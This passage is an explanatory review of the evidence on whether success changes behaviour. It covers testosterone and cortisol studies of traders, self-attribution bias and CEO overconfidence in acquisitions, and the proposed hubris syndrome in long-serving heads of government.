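Higher testosterone and better trading could be linked for several reasons. A trader who has slept well might have higher testosterone and also trade better. Some trading took place before 11 a.m., so a good start might have raised a trader's testosterone and then continued into the afternoon. Or the testosterone itself might have improved his trading.

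Larger bets probably don't explain a difference this large. Taking larger positions raises a trader's average profit and its variability in the same proportion. Suppose a very good trader's average daily profit is one fifth of its standard deviation. Doubling all his positions would raise his average by only a fifth of the original standard deviation. To raise it by the full original standard deviation, he would need positions six times as large. Coates and Gurnell describe traders on such floors as working within fixed risk limits, which would make increases like that difficult. If Coates's figure refers to the variability of daily profits, the traders probably made better trades, not just larger ones, on high-testosterone days.

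The study therefore provides little evidence about escalation. Its main result links testosterone with profit, and profit is a poor measure of risk. To test the hypothesis, Coates and Herbert would have needed to check whether traders took larger positions after a profitable day than they would have otherwise. They say only that risk preferences might shift if the high hormone levels persisted. Yong notes that they also sampled an unusually calm market, and eight days is a short time to observe a loop that supposedly builds over a whole bull market.

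Coates and Herbert predicted that cortisol would rise when traders lost money, which would have been something like a loser effect, but losses changed it little. Coates and Gurnell suggest that the firm's risk management may have prevented losses large enough to matter. Instead, cortisol rose with the variability of a trader's results (R² = 0.47). The floor's average cortisol also very closely followed the volatility of the German bond market, in which all the traders were betting (R² = 0.86). The second figure comes from only about eight daily averages, although Coates and Gurnell say they have replicated the finding in unpublished data from other firms and markets.

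### Brief and lasting rises in hormones

The hypothesis is that the same hormones can first help a trader and later harm him. In *From molecule to market* (2010), Coates, Gurnell and Sarnyai explain that a brief (acute) rise in steroid hormones may improve performance on a range of tasks, while a lasting (chronic) rise may lead to irrational choices between risk and reward.

In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues tested cortisol's effect experimentally by giving volunteers hydrocortisone for eight days, adjusting the dose to reproduce the 68% rise in cortisol that Coates and Herbert had seen in the traders. By the end, the volunteers preferred safer lotteries, and Coates and Gurnell put the increase in their risk aversion at 44%. The first tablet had no detectable effect after ninety minutes.

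This would make an individual trader more cautious during a long period of uncertainty. But if many traders become cautious while prices are falling, few will buy, and prices could fall further.

The evidence for the testosterone half of the distinction is much weaker. Coates and Gurnell cite studies of animals with more testosterone than they needed for mating or ordinary territorial defence. These animals fought too often, strayed into the open, patrolled too large an area, neglected their young and used up their fat. Some died as a result. The Cambridge account also cites evidence from users of anabolic steroids, who in extreme cases experience euphoria and mania.

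We can't learn much from either kind of evidence about a trader after a good month. Steroid users can take far more testosterone than the body produces. They also choose to take it, so they may have differed from other people before they started. Coates and Gurnell themselves criticise hormone experiments that use doses above the natural range.

Dreber and colleagues know of only one randomised trial that gave people testosterone for longer and measured their economic preferences. It compared testosterone, oestrogen and a placebo over four weeks in 200 menopausal women and found no effects. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects, and its participants were very different from young male traders. It is still the most direct test of lasting exposure, and it doesn't support the hypothesis.

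### Experiments that give men testosterone

In *The Bull of Wall Street*, Nadler, Jiao and colleagues (2017) gave men either testosterone or a placebo and had them trade an asset in a laboratory market. Everyone knew the asset's fundamental value, which depended on its expected dividends, so the researchers could measure a bubble as the amount by which the price exceeded that value. Men given testosterone bid more, and their markets had larger and longer bubbles. They were also slower to account for changes in the fundamental value.

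This experiment is the best evidence that testosterone could affect a whole market. But the researchers gave men testosterone, so the experiment tests the hormone's effects, not whether winning raises it enough to matter. Men in the same market also respond to one another's bids, so the strength of the evidence about bubbles depends more on the number of markets than on the number of men. Nadler and colleagues also note that such markets regularly produce bubbles without added testosterone, and that the bubbles shrink when people play again.

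In *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) first measured natural hormone levels in 142 men and women who traded in groups of about ten. Natural testosterone did not significantly predict how actively people traded, and neither testosterone nor cortisol predicted their profits. This differs from the London trading floor result, but these participants were not professional traders, and the study compared different people instead of following the same person from day to day.

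Cueva and colleagues then gave other men three doses of testosterone gel over 48 hours, and a placebo in a separate session. The men invested real money in two simulated stocks whose prices alternated between calm and volatile periods. With testosterone, they invested 46% more in volatile stocks, but the total amount they invested did not change significantly. The result is fragile because it comes from only 36 men, after the researchers excluded one who invested far more than the rest, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

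The men also predicted larger price rises after receiving testosterone. Once Cueva and colleagues controlled for these predictions, the effect on investment was no longer significant. They suggest that testosterone made the men more optimistic about prices, not more willing to accept a known risk. This matters for Coates's hypothesis because falling prices can correct a trader's optimism, whereas a liking for risk is not a mistaken belief that they could correct.

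Cueva and colleagues found that a single 100 mg dose of cortisol raised investment in volatile stocks by 70%. Kandasamy and colleagues had found no immediate effect, but the 100 mg dose was near the top of the usual range. According to the review *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, testosterone probably affects risk-taking through over-optimism and cortisol through a change in risk appetite, though nearly all the results come from men.

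The trial of 1,000 men by Dreber and colleagues is a much stronger test. Testosterone had no significant effect on the men's risk aversion (p = 0.21), their loss aversion (p = 0.63) or how willing they said they were to take financial risks. The risk measure was available for 954 men, enough to give strong evidence that testosterone did not reduce risk aversion by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The men's natural testosterone levels did not predict their risk-taking either.

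Dreber and colleagues describe this as a failure, in a broad sense, to replicate Cueva and colleagues' finding, since the two experiments used different tasks and the larger one gave a single dose instead of three. If testosterone mainly makes people optimistic about prices, a test of risk preferences could miss the effect. The larger trial also had no trading market, so its result may not count against the bubbles that Nadler and colleagues observed. And because participants did not learn their earnings until the end, the trial could not detect an effect that testosterone has only in men who have just won. But a significant result from 36 men is weak evidence when a trial more than twenty times as large found nothing similar.

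### Why a winner might bet more without hormones

A trader's positions can grow during a winning streak even if his attitude to risk never changes. If he always stakes 20% of his capital and six straight wins triple that capital, his stake triples too. This looks like escalation in pounds, even though he is still risking the same share of his capital. Researchers who study position size therefore have to state what they compare the positions with.

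People may also be more willing to gamble money they have recently won. Economists call this the house-money effect, after the gambler who feels he is playing with the casino's money. A trader who is £50,000 ahead might risk all of it on a bet he would reject if he were only breaking even, because losing would just return him to where he started.

The house-money effect could also reinforce itself, since further wins would give the trader more money that he was willing to gamble. But the extra risk depends on the size of the recent gain, so it should disappear when he loses the gain or starts to think of the money as his own. Under Coates's hypothesis, the extra appetite for risk should last as long as his testosterone stays high, even if he has already moved the gain somewhere he can't trade with it.

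A third possibility is that the trader behaves as before but his employer lets him risk more. After he wins, the bank might raise his risk limit, and he might use all of it, just as he used all of his old one. His positions would then grow after each success because his managers had become more confident in him. The managers might make the mistake in the table above by rewarding the trader who stakes 60% of his capital during a rising market.

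Survivorship could make traders seem to take larger risks as they win, even if none of them changed. Suppose that half the traders at a firm always stake 20% of their capital and the other half always stake 60%, and that all of them win six times in a row. The second group now has more than five times as much capital per trader as the first. Anyone who looks at the firm's most successful traders will see them taking enormous risks and may conclude that success made them reckless, even though they staked 60% from the start. If the firm also dismisses traders who lose heavily, the only big risk-takers left will be the ones who have been lucky so far.

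Selection bias also affects the stories that make the hypothesis persuasive. Coates (2012), in *Risk Factor*, begins with star traders who lose several years' profits and destabilize their banks, and suggests that their winning streaks changed them. But we hear about these traders because of their losses, and we would not hear about a trader who had an equally long streak and kept his bets the same size.

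### How much of the loop researchers have shown

The evidence from working traders shows only that testosterone and profit are associated on the same day. It doesn't establish that profit raises testosterone, that testosterone makes traders take larger positions, or that either effect carries over to the next day and accumulates.

One experiment outside trading floors comes closer to testing the whole sequence, from winning to hormone changes to risk-taking. Coates and Gurnell cite a 2014 study by Apicella, Dreber and Mollerstrom in which, according to its title, changes in testosterone after monetary wins and losses predicted later financial risk-taking. This correlation can't show that testosterone caused the later risks, because a stronger response to winning might affect both people's hormones and their choices. In the later trial, on which Apicella and Dreber also worked, researchers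 raised testosterone directly and found no effect.

There is better evidence that bad times make investors cautious. Coates and Gurnell cite several studies of brokerage data suggesting that risk aversion increased during and after the 2008 financial crisis. The hydrocortisone experiment offers one possible mechanism. Traders may therefore become bolder in a long bull market partly because nothing has frightened them for a while. This boldness would level off once the fear had worn away, as with animals that are no longer held back by old defeats.

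## Do executives learn overconfidence from success?

Executives probably do learn overconfidence from success, but researchers have found it hard to rule out other explanations. People who take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances can grow more confident from a mixed record, without any change in their hormones or dominance drive. Consistent with this, investors tend to react worse to chief executives' later acquisitions than to their first ones. But that pattern could also arise if overconfident people make more acquisitions from the start. Chief executives who win awards also do worse afterwards than similar executives who don't, though overconfidence is only one possible reason.

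### Taking credit for success

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to credit success to one's own ability and blame failure on circumstances. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) describes an early experiment in which teachers credited good teaching when their pupils progressed but blamed the pupils when they learned badly.

*Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation (thinking you are better than you are), overplacement (exaggerating how you rank against others) and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are accurate). Self-attribution bias leads most directly to overestimation. An executive who overestimates his skill at buying companies may make reckless offers without wanting to dominate anyone.

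### How a mixed record raises confidence

*Learning to be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) models a trader who doesn't know his own ability and infers it from his successes and failures. He takes too much credit for the successes and so becomes overconfident.

A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows how. Suppose a high-ability executive succeeds in 60% of his deals and a low-ability one in 40%, and an executive starts out thinking he is equally likely to be either. A success is 1.5 times as likely if his ability is high, so it should multiply his odds of high ability by 1.5. A failure should multiply them by 2/3. After one success and one failure, an unbiased executive again thinks there is a 50% chance that his ability is high.

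Suppose a biased executive gives each success twice its proper weight, so that it multiplies his odds by 3, but judges failures correctly. After one success and one failure, his odds are 3 × 2/3 = 2, so he thinks there is a 67% chance that his ability is high. After five of each, he is 97% sure. The unbiased executive, with the same record, still thinks the chance is 50%.

Success could ratchet this confidence upward or raise it only temporarily. In Gervais and Odean's model, a trader's expected overconfidence rises early in his career, then falls as he gains experience and judges his own ability better. In the simplified case, the size of the bias determines whether it falls. The table shows an executive of low ability who succeeds in exactly four of every ten deals. With the mild bias, a success multiplies his odds by 1.65 instead of 1.5.

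| Deals so far | Confidence in high ability, no bias | Mild bias | Successes count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 39.4% | 87.7% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 29.7% | 98.1% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 10.4% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 1.3% | over 99.9% |

The mildly biased executive follows the course that Gervais and Odean describe. He overrates himself by 8.6 percentage points after ten deals, 13.2 after twenty and 8.7 after fifty, and eventually learns the truth, but the strongly biased executive never does. For someone who succeeds 40% of the time, this happens when the multiplier is above about 1.84. Four successes then raise the odds he gives himself of having high ability by more than six failures lower them, so he becomes ever more certain of an ability he doesn't have.

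Even then, his confidence in his ability can't exceed 100%, whereas the dominance drive in the earlier recurrence has no natural limit. A person who is completely confident may still behave very badly.

Few executives make enough deals to reach the later rows of the table. A trader may get hundreds of results in a year, but many companies make only one or two acquisitions in decades. A chief executive with a mild bias could therefore retire while his overconfidence was still rising.

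An executive may also fail to notice his failures. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* cites research in which investors became more overconfident after successes, but no less overconfident after losses. If losses never reduce overconfidence, successes will keep raising it, at least until it reaches its ceiling. A person can also overlook losses without misjudging their causes. For example, an investor who counts only gains and losses on shares he has sold leaves out the losing shares he still holds.

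Something similar may happen with acquisitions. Kind and Twardawski (2016), in *Board Overconfidence in Mergers & Acquisitions*, cite the suggestion that managers treat completing an acquisition as a success in itself because they have beaten the other bidders. In the simplified case, an executive who counts three completed deals as successes becomes 77% sure that he has high ability, even if he gives each success its proper weight and all three deals lose money.

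### Offers after good results and good press

In 1997, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick studied the premiums that companies paid in 106 large acquisitions. A premium is the amount a buyer pays above the target's market value. A buyer that pays £1.3 billion for a company worth £1 billion needs £300 million of improvements to break even.

Buyers paid higher premiums when they had performed well recently, when the press had recently praised their chief executive, and when the chief executive scored higher on a measure of self-importance. These links were stronger when the board had many company insiders or when the chief executive also chaired it. On average, the buyers' shareholders lost money, and they lost more when the premium and the signs of hubris were greater. Hubris here means exaggerated self-confidence, not the personality change that Owen calls hubris syndrome.

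Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, can't explain the higher premiums, because buyers choose the premium they pay. But a successful company has more cash and more valuable shares to pay with, and a self-important executive may be better at attracting press coverage. Hayward and Hambrick's comparison of different executives therefore can't show that success changed any executive's opinion of himself.

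### First and later acquisitions

Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, tracked individual chief executives' acquisitions of publicly traded companies from the 1980s to 2002. They judged each acquisition by how the buyer's share price reacted to the announcement. First acquisitions had no effect on average. Later ones reduced the buyer's value by an average of 1.5%, or $300 million for a company worth $20 billion, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*.

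Chief executives were also more likely to acquire again when their previous acquisitions had done well. If success reflects skill, an unbiased executive should also become more confident after a success, so this pattern alone doesn't show bias. But good earlier results did not reduce the losses from later deals, and Billett and Qian conclude that the earlier successes were probably luck.

Doukas and Petmezas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar pattern in British purchases of private companies between 1980 and 2004. Investors reacted worse to fifth and later acquisitions within three years than to first ones. Buyers paid entirely in shares for only 5.3% of the acquisitions. This helps to exclude another explanation, that investors mark a company down because paying in shares suggests its managers think the shares are overpriced.

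Both comparisons are open to three rival explanations, the first of which is selection. Suppose that half of chief executives are overconfident throughout their careers, make four acquisitions each and lose 2% of their company's value on every one. The other half make one acquisition each and lose nothing. First acquisitions then lose 1% on average and later ones lose 2%, although no executive has changed. Comparing each executive's later deals with his own first one would rule this out. Doukas and Petmezas instead used a statistical correction for self-selection and report that selection did not explain their results, but such a correction depends on its assumptions.

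Regression to the mean can affect comparisons of the same executives' earlier and later deals. Executives who acquire again are more likely to have had a good first result, and if that result was partly luck, the next one will probably be worse. Regression should bring their results back to the average but not below it, so it could explain losses on later deals only if the average acquisition loses money. That is possible, since Doukas and Petmezas describe buyers' average returns as zero or negative.

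The third possibility is that executives buy the best targets first, leaving worse ones for later. But an executive who judged these targets correctly and acted in his shareholders' interest would stop once further acquisitions no longer added value. Worse targets therefore explain shrinking gains better than they explain losses.

An executive might knowingly make a bad acquisition to run a larger company. Billett and Qian tested this by looking at executives' purchases of their own company's shares. Net purchases were greater before later acquisitions than before first ones, which would be strange if the executives expected the deals to lose money. This makes deliberate empire-building less likely, but it doesn't show when the executives became so optimistic.

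### What investors already expect

The share price reaction to an announcement is also an imperfect measure of an acquisition's value. Suppose a company's next acquisition will add 2% to its value, and investors think it is 75% likely. The share price already includes 1.5%, so the announcement adds only 0.5%. If investors get better at predicting the company's acquisitions, its announcement returns will fall even if the acquisitions are as good as before.

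Macias, Rau and Stouraitis (2022), in *Acquirer Types and M&A Puzzles*, adjusted for these expectations in a study of 55,482 acquisitions by 8,640 American companies between 1989 and 2018. After the adjustment, returns did not decline with successive acquisitions for "marathoners", their term for the most persistent buyers, which almost never stop acquiring. Among other companies, returns still declined for purchases of large targets but not of small ones.

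If each acquisition made an executive more overconfident, the marathoners should show the steepest decline, but they don't. Macias and colleagues suggest that companies may learn to absorb other businesses by buying small ones first. Doukas and Petmezas treat five acquisitions in three years as a sign of overconfidence, but many acquisitions may also be a sign of competence.

But survivorship bias may hide some of the decline. Macias and colleagues suggest that falling returns on large acquisitions may be one reason other companies eventually stop, which would leave the better buyers as marathoners. They also followed companies rather than individual executives, and a company that acquires for decades may have several chief executives, each of whom could start with only moderate confidence. Their results are therefore evidence against a general rule that repeated acquisitions get worse, but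 executives who make a few large ones could still be overconfident.

Investors' expectations also can't easily explain the losses Billett and Qian found. If investors already expect a good acquisition, the buyer's share price may barely rise when it is announced. But for the price to fall, the acquisition must usually be worse than investors expected or reveal something bad about the buyer.

### Confident from the start, or made so by the job?

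Some executives may already be overconfident when they take the job. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, measured the confidence of chief executives at large American companies between 1980 and 1994 by their personal investments in those companies. Chief executives often hold stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price. Because much of their wealth depends on the company, it is usually prudent to use the options early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who held options until expiry as overconfident.

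These chief executives made more acquisitions, particularly of companies in other lines of business, and investors reacted more negatively to their bids. Malmendier and Tate found similar results when they instead used press descriptions of executives as confident or optimistic. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that such executives can do better than others during acquisition waves, when many companies are buying at once. If so, the returns on an acquisition are a poor guide to the executive's overconfidence.

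Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* describes two successive heads of Colgate-Palmolive from the same data. Keith Crane exercised his options before their final year and made no acquisitions. Reuben Mark, who took over in 1984, sometimes held his until the final year and made four. Because both men ran the same company, the contrast suggests that confidence belongs to the person. It doesn't show whether Mark had always been confident or had become so earlier in his career.

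Kind and Twardawski describe the case of Hewlett-Packard, which kept buying companies in 2010 after the chief executive who had made many of its acquisitions left. His interim replacement, Cathie Lesjak, had never made an acquisition as a chief executive. Two months later the company announced that it was buying 3PAR, a data-storage business, and Hewlett-Packard's value fell by 4.3%. In the 180 days before the announcement, Lesjak sold 10,050 of her Hewlett-Packard shares, while nine directors bought a total of 41,448. Kind and Twardawski infer that the board favoured the acquisition and that she did not. People sell shares for many reasons, so the case is only suggestive.

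Their larger study covers 468 acquisitions by American companies between 2009 and 2013. They estimated each board's overconfidence from its directors' recent acquisitions, including those at other companies where they were directors or executives. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of board overconfidence was associated with a five-day return that was 1.9 percentage points lower. A 10% increase in the share of overconfident directors was associated with premiums that were 3.16 points higher. The chief executive's overconfidence did not help explain premiums, possibly because boards usually decide them.

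Counting experience at other companies partly deals with the problem of worse targets, because a director who has made many acquisitions elsewhere can join a company that has made none. It doesn't rule out selection, since companies that want to make acquisitions may choose directors who like making them. The measure is also indirect. Directors who scored higher on it bought more of their own company's shares before acquisitions, but the correlation was only 0.11.

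Kind and Twardawski also cite a 2008 study by McDonald and colleagues, who found a weakly positive relation between directors' long-term experience of acquisitions and the returns on acquisitions. If recent acquisitions make people overconfident and long experience corrects them, this fits Gervais and Odean's model, which predicts that overconfidence rises and then falls. But long experience may simply make directors better at choosing targets.

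### Award-winning chief executives

Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, tested the effects of success differently, by examining how companies performed after their chief executives won awards from business magazines. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*, they compiled a list of more than 250 winners from ten sources, going back as far as 1975. After the award, the winners' companies performed worse than they had before it, and worse than matched companies whose chief executives had not won.

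The first comparison alone would show little because of regression to the mean. Magazines give executives awards after very good years, and some of that performance is luck. If half of it is luck, a company that beat the average by 20 points one year should beat it by only about 10 the next, with or without an award.

The matched group largely accounts for regression to the mean. In an earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Tate describe these executives as hypothetical award winners, whose own characteristics and companies resembled those of the real winners. Their results should have regressed too, so the winners' additional decline needs another explanation. Worse acquisition targets are an unlikely explanation, because the comparison doesn't depend on acquisitions. Matching also addresses selection, but only for characteristics that researchers can measure, so the judges may still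 have favoured charismatic executives who were already overconfident.

Even if the award itself caused the decline, overconfidence may not be the reason. A celebrated executive may neglect the company for speeches and interviews, or take risks to live up to a new reputation. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2015), a study of celebrity executives, calls fame a "double-edged sword" and advises new celebrities to be aware of the pressures it brings.

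If anything, the award winners showed the opposite of a winner effect in the strict sense, since their companies did worse after they won. An animal that overestimates itself in a fight eventually loses to a stronger one and may become more cautious. But Malmendier and Tate found that the award winners' pay rose, both in absolute terms and relative to other top executives. Shareholders bore much of the cost, so an executive whose company was failing could still have little reason to feel that he had lost.

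## Does long tenure in power change a leader's personality?

Some leaders seem to grow more reckless and contemptuous the longer they govern, but it is hard to show that power changed them. The main evidence comes from biographies of presidents and prime ministers, and from the pronouns that seven prime ministers used in parliament. Even if these leaders did change, most were winning elections while they gained years in office, so it is hard to tell which caused the change, and only a change caused by winning would resemble a winner effect.

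### Owen and Davidson's criteria

Owen published his first article on hubris in heads of government in 2006, according to the *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on his website. In 2009, he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed formal criteria in *Hubris syndrome: an acquired personality disorder?* They assessed American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years from biographies and medical histories rather than by examining them.

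Personality disorders usually begin in adolescence or early adulthood. Owen and Davidson used the word "acquired" in their title because they proposed that someone without such a disorder could develop similar behaviour much later, through holding power.

*Psychiatry and politicians* (Russell, 2011) lists the 14 features of hubris syndrome. Nine overlap with personality disorders in DSM-IV, the edition of the American psychiatric manual then in use.

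| Kind of feature | Shared with an existing disorder | Said to be unique |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Seeking self-glorification through power; acting mainly to improve one's image; disproportionate concern with presentation; messianic zeal (all narcissistic) | None |
| Identity | None | Treating oneself and the nation or organisation as one; using the royal "we" |
| Confidence | Excessive self-confidence; open contempt for others (both narcissistic) | None |
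| Accountability | Feeling accountable only to history or God (narcissistic) | Unshakable belief that history or God will vindicate one |
| Judgement | Losing contact with reality (antisocial); incompetence through neglect of policy detail (histrionic) | Restlessness and impulsive actions; letting moral rectitude override practicality, cost and outcome |

"Unique" means only that DSM-IV does not list the feature among its criteria for personality disorders. Impulsiveness probably does not meet even this definition, because DSM-IV lists it as a sign of antisocial personality disorder.

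A diagnosis requires at least three of the 14 features, including at least one of the five unique ones. This rule is loose, since it allows 280 different combinations of exactly three features, and two leaders could both qualify without sharing any features.

The rule also magnifies small errors of judgement. Suppose a reader wrongly attributes each feature to an ordinary leader 10% of the time, independently of the others. The leader would then meet the criteria 13% of the time, or 47% of the time if the error rate were 20%.

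The leader must also have held substantial power for some time before the behaviour appeared, and Owen and Davidson expect the behaviour to fade once that power is gone. Owen would not apply the diagnosis to anyone with an existing mental illness or brain damage. He and Davidson exclude people with a history of major depression to keep the syndrome separate from bipolar disorder.

In a 2008 article quoted in MacSuibhne's *What makes "a new mental illness"?*, Owen names four heads of government who developed the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair. He discusses Harry Truman, Clement Attlee and James Callaghan as leaders without hubris. But *The Hubris Syndrome* (Oldham, 2019) reports that Owen considers Truman, Ronald Reagan and Bush to have had the syndrome.

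Russell uses Richard Nixon as one of his two main examples, although Nixon is not on Owen's 2008 list. Russell also says Nixon had depression and misused alcohol. If the depression was severe enough, the exclusion rule would rule out a diagnosis of hubris syndrome.

### Judging leaders with hindsight

People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. Freedman (2011) points out in *Mental states and political decisions* that Thatcher took an enormous gamble in the Falklands in 1982. It succeeded, but if it had failed, people would still be debating her recklessness. He also asks how anyone can tell when self-confidence becomes "excessive" or concern for image "disproportionate".

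It is also unclear whether Lloyd George's personality changed. Russell quotes the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook, who wrote of Lloyd George's decline in 1921 and 1922, "Then his virtues turned to failings." Lloyd George may have become more arrogant, or Beaverbrook may have begun to see the same self-confidence as a failing once it stopped working.

Owen was not a neutral judge either, since he had led the Social Democratic Party, a rival to Thatcher's Conservatives, and had personal contact with Blair between 1998 and 2003. Owen acknowledges that his accounts of Bush and Blair lack historical distance, and Russell leaves both men out of his own review for this reason. Researchers could address these problems by giving several judges descriptions of a leader's conduct at different dates, without the name or the outcome, and checking whether they agree that the conduct got worse.

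The claim that risk increases with time in office needs careful testing, because long-serving leaders would look more hubristic even if power had no effect on them. Suppose a leader has a constant 10% chance each year of doing something that biographers will count as hubristic. The chance of at least one such episode is 34% over four years and 65% over ten. To show that tenure changes people, researchers would need to find that such episodes become more frequent the longer a leader stays in office.

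Illness and learning can also change how a leader makes decisions. John F. Kennedy handled the Bay of Pigs invasion badly in 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis well in 1962. Russell attributes the improvement to better medical treatment, including cutting back his amphetamines and steroids. Freedman thinks it more likely that Kennedy learned from the first crisis, when he had not properly questioned advice from the CIA and the military. If Freedman is right, a leader can become more careful in office after an obvious failure.

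### Hubristic people who win power

Perhaps hubristic people are simply good at getting power, rather than made hubristic by it. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership*, a comparison of Hitler, Putin and Trump, describes narcissists as very prone to become leaders. A 2013 study of American presidents, summarised by the Maudsley Philosophy Group, linked grandiose narcissism with greater overall "greatness" and several positive measures of performance. If voters or parties reward such traits, many leaders will have them before they take office.

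Selten replies that people who openly show exaggerated pride and contempt would struggle to win elections, so most of those who develop the syndrome probably functioned well beforehand. But an ambitious politician may hide his contempt while he needs other people's support and stop hiding it once he doesn't. His colleagues would see a dramatic change, though his personality would be the same. A dominant animal may likewise behave mildly only because its subordinates could leave.

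Owen allows for some selection. In an interview with The Psychologist, he confines the syndrome to people who could be said to have had "normal" personalities. But Owen (2011), in an afterword to Russell's *Psychiatry and politicians*, writes that people who acquire it often had hubristic traits long before they became leaders. The two statements are compatible if power strengthens traits that were once unremarkable. Testing this requires a measure of the leader's personality from before they gained power, but biographers usually start work after the leader has become famous.

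Selten proposes two ways to get better data. Researchers could recruit very successful young politicians and business people and follow them over time, or a group of experts could monitor heads of government who have served more than eight or ten years. Following people from early in their careers would be much more informative because it would include those who never gained power, whereas monitoring only long-serving leaders would provide no starting measurement or comparison group.

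### "We" and "I" in parliament

Researchers have tried to replace biographers' impressions with word counts. Peter Garrard, Vassiliki Rentoumi, Christian Lambert and Owen compared the language of Thatcher and Blair, whom Owen had classified as having the syndrome, with that of John Major, whom he had not. Several of the syndrome's 14 features should affect word choice, most obviously the royal "we", so one of their measures was how often a prime minister said "we" relative to "I".

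The ratio was higher throughout Thatcher's and Blair's terms than at any point in Major's, according to Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013). Changes in Thatcher's and Blair's language also seemed to match the course of their hubristic behaviour. Blair's speech, for example, changed in the run-up to the invasion of Iraq.

The comparison with Major is weak evidence. Even if pronouns had nothing to do with hubris, there would be about a one-in-three chance that Major had the lowest ratio of the three prime ministers. Long tenure also can't explain a difference that was present from the start of a premiership. Changes within each premiership are more relevant, but their value depends on whether the person who judged when the leader was being hubristic did so without knowing what the language showed. Owen, who had identified the cases,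 was also one of the researchers.

*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* provides a more independent test. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács analysed 454 short parliamentary replies and interventions by the four men who were prime minister of Hungary between 1998 and 2018, chosen because speechwriters were unlikely to have prepared them. Hungarian speakers often leave out the pronoun and indicate the person with the verb ending, so the researchers counted both pronouns and verb endings.

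| Prime minister | Term | "We" as a share of first-person pronouns | "We" endings as a share of first-person verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán | 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy | 2002–2004 | 31% | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai | 2009–2010 | 38% | 36% |
| Viktor Orbán | 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán | 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |

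Across Orbán and Gyurcsány, both measures rose significantly between the first and second terms. A general drift in Hungarian political speech doesn't explain this, because Bajnai came after Gyurcsány and used "we" less. But some samples are tiny. Gyurcsány's first-term figure comes from only 26 pronouns, about six of them "we".

A prime minister may also say "we" more in a second term because he has more of a record to defend. He can say "we cut taxes" only after his government has cut them. Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that high-status people use "we" relatively often, which may show concern for the group. They answer that Orbán used "we" verb endings more than other prime ministers, who had similar status. But in his second term Orbán had a two-thirds majority in parliament, so he could speak for many more members.

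Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022) applied the same approach to business in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, exploring whether machine learning could recognise hubris in chief executives' speech. Selten considers their results promising. Magyari and colleagues cite earlier work in which hubristic chief executives used "we" more, while other research linked narcissism with "you", which suggests that hubristic and narcissistic people may speak differently. But an algorithm trained on executives whom people have labelled hubristic learns to reproduce those labels. It can make the judgements faster and more consistent, though this doesn't show that the labels were right.

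### Experiments on power and expectation

Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem of selection because researchers can choose at random who is made to feel powerful. Priming studies create this feeling briefly, for example by asking people to remember having power over someone. The review *Power and Autistic Traits* cites such studies as evidence that feeling powerful can make people behave in some ways more like people with autism, and relates this to the reduced empathy in Owen's syndrome. It suggests that power may strengthen tendencies that were already stronger than average.

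However, feeling powerful for a few minutes is very different from governing for ten years. An immediate effect doesn't show that the effect grows over time. If anything, it would predict that leaders change soon after taking office, whereas Owen thinks the syndrome becomes more likely with time. Participants in these studies also don't have to defeat anyone, so the results concern power rather than winning.

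Owen hopes that neuroscience will eventually explain the syndrome. In 2008, he suggested that prolonged stress in office might reset a leader's dopamine system, much as he believes long-distance running resets a runner's. In his 2011 afterword, he cites an experiment on 35 people with Parkinson's disease. Patients given a placebo released dopamine if they had been told there was a 75% chance it was the real drug, but not if they had been told 25% or 50%. Owen compares this with a powerful person's confident expectations. The experiment shows that a strong expectation can release dopamine in these patients, but they had no unusual power, and the researchers did not test whether repeated expectations cause a lasting change.

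### The dispute over the diagnosis

Neither the American DSM nor the World Health Organization's ICD recognises hubris syndrome. Selten argues for including it by applying the method Eli Robins and Samuel Guze developed in 1970 to decide whether a psychiatric diagnosis is valid. The method's five steps are clinical description, laboratory study, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up and family study.

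Selten considers Owen and Davidson's description of hubris syndrome very good, but he finds some of their criteria too complicated and proposes his own. He relies on the studies of speech for laboratory evidence. He thinks doctors can distinguish the syndrome fairly easily from mania, drug use and antisocial personality disorder, but not from narcissistic personality disorder. He knows of no systematic follow-up. He thinks family studies would be of little use because usually only one member of a family gains great power.

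By Selten's own account, the syndrome has a description and some suggestive laboratory evidence, but not what the other steps require. Nobody has shown that independent experts would agree on who has it, partly because hubristic leaders are unlikely to sit through the interviews psychiatrists normally use to check this. He concludes that there is enough reason to consider including the syndrome, but he seems to base this more on the harm such leaders can do than on the results of the five steps.

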